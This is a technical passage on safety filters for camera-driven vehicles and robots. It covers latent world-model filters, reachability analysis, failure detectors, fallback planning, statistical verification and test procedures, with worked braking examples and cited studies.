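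### Why states that look alike get the same decision

Suppose the car from the earlier examples is 110 metres behind the stopped lorry at 20 m/s, and the task policy proposes to coast for another second. On a dry road the safety value would fall from +85 to +65, which is harmless. On ice it would fall from +10 to −10. If the camera records the same picture in both cases, the filter must either allow the action in both or refuse it in both. Allowing it lets the car on ice pass the last point at which it could stop, while refusing it makes the car on the dry road brake with 85 metres to spare. Changing the threshold only changes which of these errors the filter makes.

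Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that this holds for every filter whose only inputs are the latent state and the proposed action, however good its classifier is. They also separate two causes. The encoder may have dropped a detail that a second encoder can recover from the same image, or the image may never have contained the detail, in which case no encoder can recover it.

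### Ordinary and infrared cameras

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a danger that an ordinary camera can barely detect. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The task policy left the pan where it was. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials with a latent filter trained on ordinary and infrared images, but in only 3 with a filter trained on ordinary images alone.

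The ordinary-camera filter intervened early enough, at about 69°C on average, but its recovery policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded sequence, its world model predicted that the wax would overheat even if the arm lifted the pan. Training on such predictions does little to teach a recovery policy to lift the pan.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much an encoded image reveals about whether the wax is overheating:

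information share = 1 − (uncertainty left after seeing the image) / (uncertainty before)

The information share was 0.22 for ordinary images, 0.80 for infrared and 0.85 for both together. Accuracy partly hides this difference because safe images were far more common than unsafe ones. A simple classifier got 87 per cent of the ordinary images right, but its accuracy was 63 per cent when both groups counted equally, and guessing would give 50. The information share also comes from a trained classifier, so it is a lower estimate, and a low figure can mean that the classifier missed something.

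A third filter received only ordinary images but had to predict the infrared images during training. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, at an average of about 67°C (standard deviation 4°C). The filter that received infrared images intervened at about 71°C (standard deviation 1.5°C). The extra training taught the recovery policy what to do, but the filter still could not determine how close the danger was.

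For cars, this suggests fitting special sensors, such as grip sensors, only to the vehicles that collect training data. Production cars would then have a better recovery policy but would still need to intervene early. The wax test was easy for such a policy because the arm could only move up and down, whereas a car has to choose between steering and braking.

### Failures that become visible too late

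Some failures, such as a skid on ice, are obvious in an image once they happen but hard to predict from earlier images.

Kim and colleagues reproduced this problem with an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Ordinary images were enough to recognise a spill (information share 0.96), but they did not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model gave a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

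They then used the recorded spills to set each filter's threshold so that it would let through about 12 per cent of such movements. This procedure, conformal calibration, works only if later cases resemble the recorded ones. Both filters then allowed the arm to pour from a full bottle in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring does no harm, the filter with touch allowed 60 per cent of the movements and the camera-only filter allowed 18 per cent. After calibration, the camera-only filter was as safe as the other but refused most harmless movements.

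### Measuring how much caution a latent state forces on a filter

Mootz and colleagues quantify this drawback with a measure called overlap, which engineers can compute from recorded driving. They label each recorded action as safe or hazardous, and group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous action.

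For example, one cell might contain 40 safe actions and no hazards, another 50 safe actions and one hazard, and a third 10 safe actions and 30 hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every action in the last two cells. It therefore refuses 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 60 per cent.

A single hazard is enough to mark 50 safe actions as unsafe here, so the result depends on how finely the engineer divides the data. The overlap is useful for comparing latent states under the same division, but it does not predict how many actions a finished filter will reject, because a trained classifier can distinguish between actions within a cell.

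The test was a simulated maze in which a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block's position changed between runs and was visible only in the camera images. A refused action made the ball brake. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs and set each threshold to accept about 2 per cent of hazards:

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
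|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| World model trained with safety labels as well | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The last column shows that a filter that could not detect the block still met the 2 per cent target on average, even though it accepted almost one in six of the hazards the block caused, because those were only a small share of all hazards. Engineers should therefore count missed hazards separately for each type.

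To confirm that the first filter could not detect the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It rejected the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in 116, producing 484 needless interventions and 116 missed hazards. The block was in the images, so the encoder had discarded it. The filter with the separate encoder was correct on both scenes in 86 per cent of the pairs.

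Without a filter, the planner got the ball to 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all runs ended in a contact. With the filter that used a separate encoder, the ball still reached 72 per cent of the goals, and contacts fell to 7 per cent of runs. The other two filters reduced contacts further, to 4 and 1 per cent, but mainly by stopping the ball, which reached only 39 and 32 per cent of the goals.

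The separate encoder also had a different network structure and an additional training target, the braking time, so the improvement may not come only from separating it. The result covers only one maze and one world model, but it agrees with Tabbara and colleagues' earlier finding that encoders trained further for safety usually gave better filters than frozen ones. An engineer who already has a world model for planning can add a safety encoder without retraining the world model.

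### Finding the scenes that mislead a driving policy

The task policy may misread an image even if the image contains everything necessary. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) presents a way to find such scenes before deployment. Its main example is a light aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a turning rate. The aircraft fails if it is 10 metres or more from the centreline.

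1. Lay a grid over the aircraft's position and heading, with 101 points along each of three axes.
2. For each of these million or so states, render the camera image in a flight simulator, pass it to the network and store the resulting turning rate.
3. Solve the reachability equation with the stored turning rates.
4. Label every image from a state inside the resulting tube as a failure image.

The equation in step 3 has no maximum over controls, because the policy has already chosen one for each state:

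min { ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)) ,  l(x) − V(x,t) } = 0

The solution gives the backward reachable tube under this policy. The states outside the tube form the policy's feasible set for the chosen horizon, which Guan and Li's feasibility indicator F estimates from simulated runs.

The grid covers only the three state variables, not the pixels, and the method renders each image only once. The analysis took 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a complete run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days.

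One of the failures it exposed occurred in the morning, when the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft stayed on when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the image with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. A random search needed 145 simulated runs on average to find this failure, or about 15 minutes at six seconds per run. The tube is therefore more useful for mapping all the states that lead to failure than for finding a first example.

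They also analysed a wheeled indoor robot with a forward-facing camera, which is closer to a car. The robot drove into a glass door because it could see the floor behind the glass. With five state variables, this analysis took 6.5 days. A road car in traffic would be harder to analyse, because the image also depends on the position of every other vehicle, and each vehicle adds several variables.

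### Training a detector on those scenes

The tube is not available on an unfamiliar runway. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) therefore trained a detector to recognise failure images directly. They used 240,000 labelled images from three runways, covering morning and night, and clear and overcast skies.

Gupta and colleagues found that a simpler method, which labels an image as dangerous whenever the network's position estimate is far off, gives the wrong labels. The aircraft later corrected some large errors without harm, but some small ones led it off the runway. Disagreement among five versions of the network was also an unreliable sign of danger, because in some failing states all five gave the same wrong estimate.

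Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a neural network that also takes the time of day and cloud cover as inputs. They tested the new detector in the evening, which its training data did not include, on the three familiar runways and two new ones. With an ordinary threshold, it flagged 98.0 per cent of the failure images and classified 94.3 per cent of all images correctly. After calibration for a target of 99.5 per cent, it flagged 99.2 per cent of the failure images, but overall accuracy fell to 89.8 per cent. Accuracy on one of the new runways was about 71 per cent, and nearly all the errors there were false alarms. The calibration images came from the familiar conditions, so the target did not strictly apply to the new ones.

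Most of the detector's mistakes were near the edge of the tube, where two almost identical images can lead to different outcomes. A detector that uses one image at a time therefore has the same difficulty as a latent filter. Gupta and colleagues suggest giving it a short history of images as well.

### What slowing down achieved

When the detector flags an image, the simplest fallback lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. The original network continues to steer, and the speed keeps falling until the detector accepts an image or the aircraft stops. In the 2024 test this cut the share of starting states that led to failure by 42 per cent, from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. The 2023 version had achieved a similar cut, from 28.23 to 16.86 per cent. The detector and fallback slowed the system from 33 steps a second to 25, adding 10 milliseconds to each step, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels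 20 centimetres.

These percentages apply to the range of positions and headings in the analysis. They do not measure how often an aircraft would leave the runway in ordinary use, when it would rarely be near the edge and pointing outwards. From some of the remaining failing states, even a perfect vision network could not have kept the aircraft on the runway.

The fallback also brakes very gently. If the detector flags 25 images a second, the deceleration is 0.25 m/s², and an aircraft at 5 m/s needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. The tube covers only ten seconds, so the fallback may have delayed some failures beyond that time without preventing them. At the same deceleration, a car at 20 m/s would need 800 metres to stop.

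Slowing down also tightens turns more reliably in the aircraft model than it would in a car. The controller sets the aircraft's turning rate directly, so at a given turning rate, halving the speed halves the turning radius. A car's turning radius depends mainly on its steering angle, so slowing down tightens the turn only if the tyres were sliding.

### What a fallback can rely on

In this design, the detector, the steering and the decision to resume normal speed all depend on the same camera. If low sun blinds it, the network may steer wrongly and the detector may miss the problem at the same time. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a related weakness in safety monitors that take their input from the perception system they are meant to protect. A second perception system offers some protection, but only if it is different enough from the first not to make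 the same error.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a second sensor. When the detector flagged an image, the controller took its position and heading from a simulated GPS receiver with small random errors. This clearly reduced the set of failing states. However, the switch to GPS still depended on the camera-based detector, so when it missed a misleading image, the misled network stayed in control. GPS also cannot detect obstacles such as a stopped lorry. For those, a car would need radar or a laser scanner, and the detector would have to check those sensors too.

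### Keeping a safe way out in reserve

A fallback chosen after the camera fails may come too late, so *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) makes the planner keep one available at all times. The method starts from the measurements that remain reliable without the vision network, which in a car could be speed and yaw rate. A recovery set is a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely using only those measurements. For a drone, one such set is being on the ground away from roads.

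At every step, the planner computes two plans, which must begin with the same action. The ordinary plan uses the camera to carry out the task. The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without the camera, for every disturbance and every camera error within set bounds. If a monitor reports a camera fault at the next step, the vehicle has already taken the first step of the fallback plan and can carry out the rest.

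In the braking example, suppose the camera measures the gap to the lorry to within 2 metres, and the planner is checking whether the car can coast for one more step of 0.1 seconds. The car would travel 2 metres in that step and then need 25 metres to stop. With the 2-metre measurement error added, the planner can allow this only if the measured gap is at least 29 metres. Otherwise the shared first action has to be braking. Full braking in a straight line doesn't need the camera, so the fallback works even if the next image is useless.

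Sinha and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated drone crossing a busy road. Their planner slowed the drone before the road until it had a plan to land on the far side without vision. Another planner looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, and the drone came down on the road. Both planners received a perfect fault signal, so the comparison shows the value of planning a fallback in advance but does not test fault detection.

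If the monitor detects every fault, the method keeps the vehicle within its limits for any camera fault, as long as a valid plan exists at the start. With a real monitor, the guarantee also depends on how many faults the engineer has recorded for calibration. With an accepted miss rate of 5 per cent and 99 recorded faults, a run under the same conditions as the recordings has at least a 94 per cent chance of staying safe. New conditions lower this figure by an amount that is hard to calculate, and they can cause faults suddenly. In a taxiing simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a network trained on clear mornings lost the centreline as soon as rain began, and all 20 simulated aircraft left the runway.

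| Fallback | What it relies on after the alarm | Cost in ordinary driving | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | A sensor that does not share the camera's fault | Extra hardware | The sensor cannot measure the danger |
| Slowing down | Brakes, and steering from the camera until the car stops | Delays after false alarms | The alarm leaves too little room, or stopping there is dangerous |
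| Reserved recovery set | Speed and other internal measurements | Larger gaps and earlier braking | The monitor misses the fault, or no recovery set is within reach |

Slowing down is enough at walking pace on a closed site, where a stopped vehicle endangers nobody. At road speed, a reserved recovery set is a better basis for the fallback, and a second sensor makes it less restrictive by giving the fallback plan more information. Deciding what counts as a recovery set is difficult. A car stopped in a motorway lane is not safe, so the planner would have to keep the hard shoulder within reach. Where there is no hard shoulder, it might find no valid plan, and the engineer would have to accept an outcome that only reduces the danger, such as a gradual stop in the lane with the hazard lights on.

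## What can still be proved, and what has to be tested

The guarantee from reachability analysis is conditional. If V is zero or more and the car follows the safest control, it stays out of the failure set, provided that five premises hold. The formula for the car behind the stopped lorry meets all five by assumption. A learned policy that drives from camera images weakens every one of them:

| Premise | In the braking example | With a learned, camera-based policy |
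|---|---|---|
| The dynamics are correct | Full braking gives exactly 8 m/s² | A simulator or world model predicts the motion, possibly with the wrong grip |
| Disturbances stay within known bounds | Nothing disturbs the car | A learned adversary covers only the disturbances it has found |
| The controller knows the state | The gap and speed are exact | A network infers the state from an image that may not show all of it |
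| V is exact | A formula gives V | A network approximates V |
| The control acts in time | The brakes respond at once | The camera, networks and actuators add delay |

The proof fails if any one premise fails. Chen and colleagues accept that SAGE loses the hard guarantee. The 13 new failures in Guan and Li's tests show how far trained networks can fall short of a theorem about exact sets. Other researchers have kept a proof by narrowing what it covers.

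### How a small error moves the boundary

Training reduces an average error, but a safety filter depends mostly on where V crosses zero. Suppose a network has learned V for a car at 20 m/s, with gaps spread evenly from 0 to 100 metres. Its estimate is exact except between 20 and 25 metres, where it is 6 metres too high. The average error is only 0.3 metres, and the same 6-metre error at a gap of 80 metres would do no harm. But the true V between 20 and 25 metres lies between −5 and 0, so the estimate is positive throughout the band, which marks it as safe and moves the boundary from 25 metres to 20. A filter that brakes at 20 metres lets the car hit the lorry at about 9 m/s.

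Engineers usually don't know the true V, so they can't measure even the average error. They can measure the critic loss, which compares the network's estimate with a target computed partly from the network's own estimates. In the stationary-car example, with γ = 0.99, the estimate of −3 differs from its target by only 8 centimetres, although it is wrong by 8 metres. In general, the error in V can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between an estimate and its target, or 100 times here.

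Small overestimates can also add up. At fifty steps a second, braking from 20 m/s takes 125 steps. If the estimate at each step is 4 centimetres above its target, the estimate at the start of braking is almost 5 metres too high. Training can penalise such errors more heavily, as Feng and colleagues do for states that the network wrongly classifies as safe. This makes dangerous errors rarer but sets no limit on them.

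Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) warn in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* that training often ends with a critic loss near zero and a value function that is still wrong. They trained a policy for a small drone to overtake another on the way to a gate. From starting states the network rated as safe, the drone succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time under random disturbances. In a simulated motorway overtaking task, the figure was 99.2 per cent.

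### Testing the learned safe set by sampling

One remedy treats the learned safe set as a claim to test. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a threshold δ and count every state with an estimated V of at least δ as safe.
2. Draw N states from this set, independently and at random.
3. Simulate the recovery policy from each state and count the failures, k.
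4. Find the smallest rate ε for which the probability of k or fewer failures in N runs is at most β.
5. If ε is too high, raise δ and test the smaller set.

The probability in step 4 comes from the binomial formula:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The engineer can then claim, with confidence 1 − β, that the recovery policy fails from at most a fraction ε of the safe set. The method needs no information about how the network works, so it covers errors in the critic and in the recovery policy alike.

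If there are no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N. To claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, the engineer needs 0.999^N ≤ 0.001, so

N ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.999) = 6,904.3

Showing with 99.9% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs takes 6,905 independent runs without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 9,200 runs, and five failures raise it to about 16,500. At five minutes a run on a test track, 6,905 runs would take 575 hours, so in practice the evidence has to come from a simulator.

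The claim holds only for that simulator and the distribution from which the engineer drew the states. If fewer than one start in a thousand is on ice, a policy that crashes on every icy start can still meet a 0.1 per cent limit. The runs must also be independent. Taking 100 recorded scenes and varying each one slightly 70 times gives 7,000 runs, but far less evidence than 7,000 separate scenes. The rate is per start, so to convert it to crashes per kilometre the engineer must also know how often the car gets into such states.

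Repeating the test at several thresholds weakens the confidence, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. With ten thresholds at 99.9 per cent confidence each, the confidence in all ten together may be as low as 99 per cent. Lin and Bansal avoid the problem by setting β to 10⁻¹⁶. They can set β this low because they simulate millions of runs.

Their main example simulates three cars that move at constant speed and must not collide, with nine state variables in all. When they allowed no failures in the sample, they could claim that 99.999 per cent of the set was safe, but a few states with badly overestimated values raised the threshold everywhere and so shrank the set. Accepting 99.974 per cent let them enlarge the verified set by 45 per cent.

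Lin and Bansal therefore also retrain the network on the smallest margins that occurred in simulation, weighting errors on the cautious side a thousandth as much as other errors. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, they could not verify any safe set at 99.99 per cent before retraining. Afterwards they verified one with a volume of 0.19, compared with 0.37 for the easier landing without such zones.

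The simulations contained no disturbance, and Lin and Bansal leave the worst-case disturbance to future work. An engineer could add a learned adversary in step 3, but the result would then hold only for that adversary.

### Certifying a region around one state

Sampling says little about the particular state a car is in now. Li and colleagues check that state directly, for every disturbance within a bound. They start from a reach-avoid value function that applies the discount differently:

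V(x) = max over u, min over w, of min { l(x), max{ r(x), γ · V(x′) } }

The function r(x) is positive inside the target. Multiplying V(x′) by a positive γ cannot change its sign, so an exact solution puts the boundary in the right place for any γ between 0 and 1. The discounted equation used by most of the policies described earlier does not guarantee this. In practice, a low γ still makes sign errors more likely. At γ = 0.9, a target 50 steps away contributes only half a per cent of its margin, so a small network error can reverse the sign.

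The certificate itself does not rely on the learned value. The program simulates the learned policy from the current state without disturbances and records the sequence of controls. It then calculates how far the car could stray from this path if it started up to ε_x away and met any permitted disturbance:

Δ_t = Lᵗ · ε_x + (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) · b

L is the largest factor by which one step can increase the difference between two states, and b is the most that a disturbance can add to that difference in one step. If the margin is a distance, the program subtracts Δ_t from it at every step. If the path still reaches the target and every margin stays positive, the certificate covers every state within ε_x of the start.

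Suppose ε_x is 10 centimetres, L is 1.05 and b is 1 centimetre. The car could be 1.1 metres off the path after 30 steps and 5.4 metres off after 60. A path that clears an obstacle by 2 metres would therefore pass the check over 30 steps but fail it over 60. Li and colleagues also describe a slower version that solves a series of optimisation problems to get tighter limits. Both versions ran ten times a second in their examples, over horizons of 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the cars.

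With the tighter version, every sampled starting state in the certified set succeeded in both the drone and motorway tasks. This is consistent with the proof but doesn't test it severely, because the disturbances were random and the proof covers the worst possible ones.

On a real car, the region around the state allows for errors of up to ε_x in the measured position and speed. The proof covers only the recorded control sequence, with no corrections along the way. This makes the proof conservative, because a car that steers back towards its path would stray less. The guarantee no longer holds if the car instead follows new actions that the network chooses later.

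Li and colleagues then flew real drones from 50 certified starts. The drone overtook successfully from all 50, after they excluded a few crashes caused by low batteries or by sunlight that disrupted the motion-capture cameras. Excluding those crashes is reasonable for checking the mathematics, which assumes a known state and working motors. A test of a road car has to count such failures, because passengers would be exposed to them.

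### Extending the proof to camera images

To certify a policy that drives from images, an engineer needs to know which images the camera could record in each state. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, replace the camera with an image generator, a network that produces an image from the car's state and ten random numbers. The random numbers stand for lighting, road texture and other changes in appearance.

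For each of 2,000 randomly drawn starting states, a verification program calculates limits on where the car could go over a fixed number of steps, whatever values the ten numbers take. It also allows for a fixed difference between real and generated images. A start counts as verified if the car cannot leave its lane within those limits. The guarantee is semi-probabilistic because it covers only a random sample of starts but every appearance the generator can produce.

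With confidence 1 − δ, the proportion of all starts that are safe is at least

(verified starts / N) − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

For N = 2,000 and 99.9 per cent confidence, the second term is 4.4 percentage points. Even if the program verified all 2,000 starts, the engineer could claim only 95.6 per cent. This formula is loose when failures are rare, and Lin and Bansal's binomial formula would give 99.65 per cent from the same 2,000 successes.

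The result depends more heavily on the generator. Ma and colleagues assume that for every real image, some choice of the ten numbers makes the generator produce a picture within the fixed difference of that image. Test images can show that this assumption is false, but they can't prove that it holds in weather or lighting that nobody has recorded. They trained the generator on 20,000 pairs of states and images for the CARLA driving simulator, then adapted it to a one-tenth-scale car with 400 hand-labelled images.

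They also assume that the car's dynamics are known, and their lane-following tests involve no other traffic. To keep the calculation manageable, they use greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. With a 90-degree field of view, a lorry 25 metres ahead would be about one pixel wide, so the resolution is far too low for driving in traffic. The method does show how to include a camera in a proof, and in their tests it gave much higher guaranteed probabilities than three competing training methods.

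### Adjusting to prediction errors on the road

The methods described so far set their bounds before the car drives, so they cannot respond when conditions differ from what was assumed. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) measures the world model's prediction error while the system runs. When a new image arrives, the encoder calculates the latent state from it, and the error is the distance between this state and the one the world model predicted.

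The filter uses recent errors to draw a ball around the next prediction. Instead of the safety value of the predicted state alone, it takes the lowest value that it can find in the ball. Large errors make the ball bigger and the filter more cautious. The rule for the size of the ball is adaptive conformal inference:

α_next = α_now + λ · (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last error was larger than the ball's radius and 0 otherwise, and α is the target rate of misses. The next radius is large enough to cover a proportion 1 − α_next of the recorded errors, up to a fixed maximum. In the experiments, α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, so each miss lowers α_now by 0.04, which enlarges the ball, and each hit raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

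Cao and Bansal tested the idea on a simulated Dubins' car that moves 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. One competing filter used disagreement between several prediction networks as its warning signal. The networks all made the same mistake, so their disagreement stayed low until the car hit the obstacle. Another filter checked the critic against its own training target, but both came from the same wrong world model, and the car crashed as well. The filter that used prediction error directly steered the car clear, because the error rose as soon as the car entered the zone.

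This is useful evidence about which signal to monitor, though the detailed comparison covers a single illustrated run. The theorem behind the method is much weaker than the experiment suggests, because it only limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. For a 100-step run with the settings from Cao and Bansal's simulated robot-arm test, it guarantees with 95 per cent probability that this happens in at most 47 per cent of steps. It does not directly limit collisions, since the safety value may be wrong even inside the ball. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

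A reactive method can respond too late on ice, because the error appears only once the car is on the slippery surface. A car at 20 m/s then needs 100 metres to stop, so if a lorry is 60 metres ahead, braking alone can't prevent a collision even if the error is detected immediately. The extra calculation also raises the time per decision from about 18 to 40 milliseconds on the hardware used, and a car at that speed travels 80 centimetres in 40 milliseconds.

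### Keeping a proof while the car drives

Set-based safety layers take a stricter approach, using a model with fixed error bounds to calculate a set that contains every state the car could reach. A trajectory safeguard uses this set to check each new plan before the car carries it out. The plan must end in a safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, and the whole set must stay clear of obstacles. If the plan fails, the car follows the safe ending of the last plan that passed. Action projection uses the same calculation to make the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the set clear.

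Suppose the sensors measure the gap to the lorry as 30 metres, give or take 1 metre, and the speed as 20 m/s, give or take 0.5. The car can brake at between 7 and 8 m/s². If each value is at the middle of its range, the car would stop with 3.3 metres to spare. In the worst case, it needs 30 metres to stop and has only 29, so the layer must already have started braking. At a measured gap of 33 metres, coasting for another tenth of a second would fail the check by 7 centimetres. Action projection would replace coasting with braking at about 0.2 m/s², whereas a switch would brake fully.

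Many such layers represent the sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon with parallel opposite sides. A computer can apply a linear equation to a zonotope exactly by transforming its centre and vectors. Nonlinear equations, such as those for tyre forces, require extra vectors to cover the approximation error, which makes the set larger and the layer more conservative.

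The proof holds at every step for all disturbances within the bounds, which a trained critic alone cannot guarantee. But the layer needs a reliable model and a measured state. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the need for a model. Its method calculates the set of all models consistent with recorded states and bounded noise, and shrinks that set as new records arrive. The paper demonstrates this on numerical examples, and the method covers linear and polynomial systems. The method still needs measured states, and its guarantee no longer holds if the noise exceeds the assumed bound.

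Replacing the measured state with a camera image makes the sets much harder to calculate. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that following a set through a large vision network takes a lot of computation and produces a result too loose to use. They instead follow the set only through the smaller network that chooses the action. Random tests then give a limit on how much the action changes when the camera shifts slightly, but this limit does not show whether the original action was safe. They ran their tests on a robot arm.

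Guan and Li raise a different objection to runtime checks. A safety layer can block a dangerous action but leave the car in a state that the task policy can't handle. If the layer stops a car safely in a junction, for example, the task policy may be unable to continue from there. An engineer can address this by requiring the safe manoeuvre to end in the task policy's feasible set, but then has to estimate that set, usually with another network.

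### Calculating a collision instead of learning it

If the positions of other cars are known, a program can work out whether a planned path hits one of them, so a network does not need to learn this from examples. Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026) apply this argument in *DriveReferee* to a driving model that generates a planned path and a video of what should happen next. A separate network turns the camera images into an overhead map of the drivable area and of the space that vehicles will occupy. A fixed rule then simulates the car along the planned path and checks its four corners and centre against the map at each step.

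To test whether learning the rule would help, Yu and colleagues trained a network on 66,385 labelled paths and gave it the same predicted map as the fixed rule. On 12,146 recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, the fixed rule's driving score was 0.01 points higher out of 100, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 points lower to 0.15 points higher. Because both methods used the same map and candidate paths, this is good evidence that learning the final check adds little. An engineer can also inspect a fixed rule and correct it without retraining.

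The rule still makes mistakes, even with a correct map. On 5,300 paths from scenes that the original driving model had failed, it detected 79 per cent of collisions and 63 per cent of departures from the drivable area. It misses some cases because it checks only five points on the car, using a grid of 40-centimetre cells. The corner of another car can push into the middle of a door without touching any of those points. Checking the whole rectangle, as Jiang and colleagues do, should catch such cases without any training.

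With predicted maps, the distance to the edge of the drivable area was wrong by 50 centimetres on average. Whenever the first path looked unsafe, the system requested one alternative from the driving model. This fixed 53 of the 1,060 scenes that the model originally failed, but caused failures in 9 scenes that it originally passed. Checking paths at runtime raised the model's score by 0.30 points, while Yu and colleagues raised it by 0.92 by training the model to prefer paths that passed the check. Doing both gave no measurable gain over training alone. All the scenes used replayed traffic that did not react.

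The argument covers the margin l(x) but not the safety value V(x). Each planned path lasts four seconds, so a path passes the check even if it ends with the car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres behind the stopped lorry, when braking can no longer prevent a crash. An engineer can keep the fixed rule and add full braking to the end of every path before checking it, as a trajectory safeguard does. A learned safety value is justified despite its uncertainty when one or two fixed manoeuvres are not enough, for example when the car has to steer out of a skid.

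### A test procedure for a recovery policy

None of these proofs covers a complete camera-driven car, so an engineer has to combine them with tests. Before testing, the engineer should freeze the networks, set the thresholds and passing criteria, and choose starting states that were not used in training. The engineer should then do two matching runs from each state, one with the task policy alone and one with the recovery policy available.

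The engineer should sort the starting states into groups, because the same test result can mean different things for different starts. If the task policy fails from a start, the engineer should look for any sequence of controls that would have avoided the failure, using an exact solver on a simplified model or a long search in the simulator. If the search finds one, the start is recoverable in the broad sense that failure was avoidable. To judge a method like Guan and Li's, the sequence must also return the car to the task policy's feasible set. If the search finds none, the start may be unrecoverable or the search may have missed a solution, so the engineer should report how thorough the search was.

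| Starting state | What should happen | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| The task policy stays safe alone | The task policy keeps control | Needless takeovers, and new failures |
| Some control avoids failure | The recovery policy saves the car | Missed dangers, late takeovers, failed recoveries, and runs that never resume |
| The search finds no way out | The recovery policy reduces the harm | Impact speed, compared with full braking |

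In a missed danger, the task policy keeps control until no rescue is possible. An engineer can distinguish this from a failed recovery by restarting the simulator from successive moments before the crash to find the last one from which a rescue still works. If the recovery policy took over before that moment and the car still crashed, the recovery policy failed. If it took over later or never, the error was in the critic or the threshold.

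Results should report harm to previously safe runs separately, as a fraction of those runs, because a total can hide it. Cao and Bansal did this in their robot-arm test. For each condition, they replayed 20 failed runs and 20 successful ones, and counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved. But replaying fixed actions does not show whether the task policy can continue after an intervention. In their simulations, where the policy had to continue, more runs ended unfinished. Driving results should also include unnecessary stops on a motorway, even when nothing hits the car.

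The engineer should repeat the test at different levels of grip and in different lighting, such as low sun, night and the exit of a tunnel. Some combinations of grip and lighting should be absent from the training data. The true grip should change without the filter receiving the new value, and some runs should move from dry road to ice halfway through. The latent filters that could not detect a hazard became either dangerous or needlessly cautious, so the engineer should count missed dangers and needless takeovers separately for each condition. The test should also include delayed images. When Cao and Bansal delayed images by ten frames, or two thirds of a second, the best competing filter rescued only half as many runs as theirs.

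Reporting results separately for each combination of conditions requires many more runs. Thirty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure, so covering every combination of four levels of grip and four kinds of lighting would take almost 48,000. In addition to random runs, the engineer should search deliberately for failures, using an adversary that controls the other cars or the grip. The engineer should report the results of this search separately, because the number of failures in a targeted search does not estimate how often they happen on the road.

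The last stage tests a real vehicle on a closed track, with soft obstacles and a safety driver. Track tests cannot provide enough runs to confirm a limit of 0.1 per cent, but they can show whether the simulator is accurate enough to trust. Before each run, the engineer should simulate it from the same starting conditions, then compare the predicted braking distance, rotation, delay and moment of takeover with the measurements. If the car brakes less strongly or reacts later than the model allows, the simulated failure rate no longer applies, and the engineer has to correct the model and repeat the simulations.
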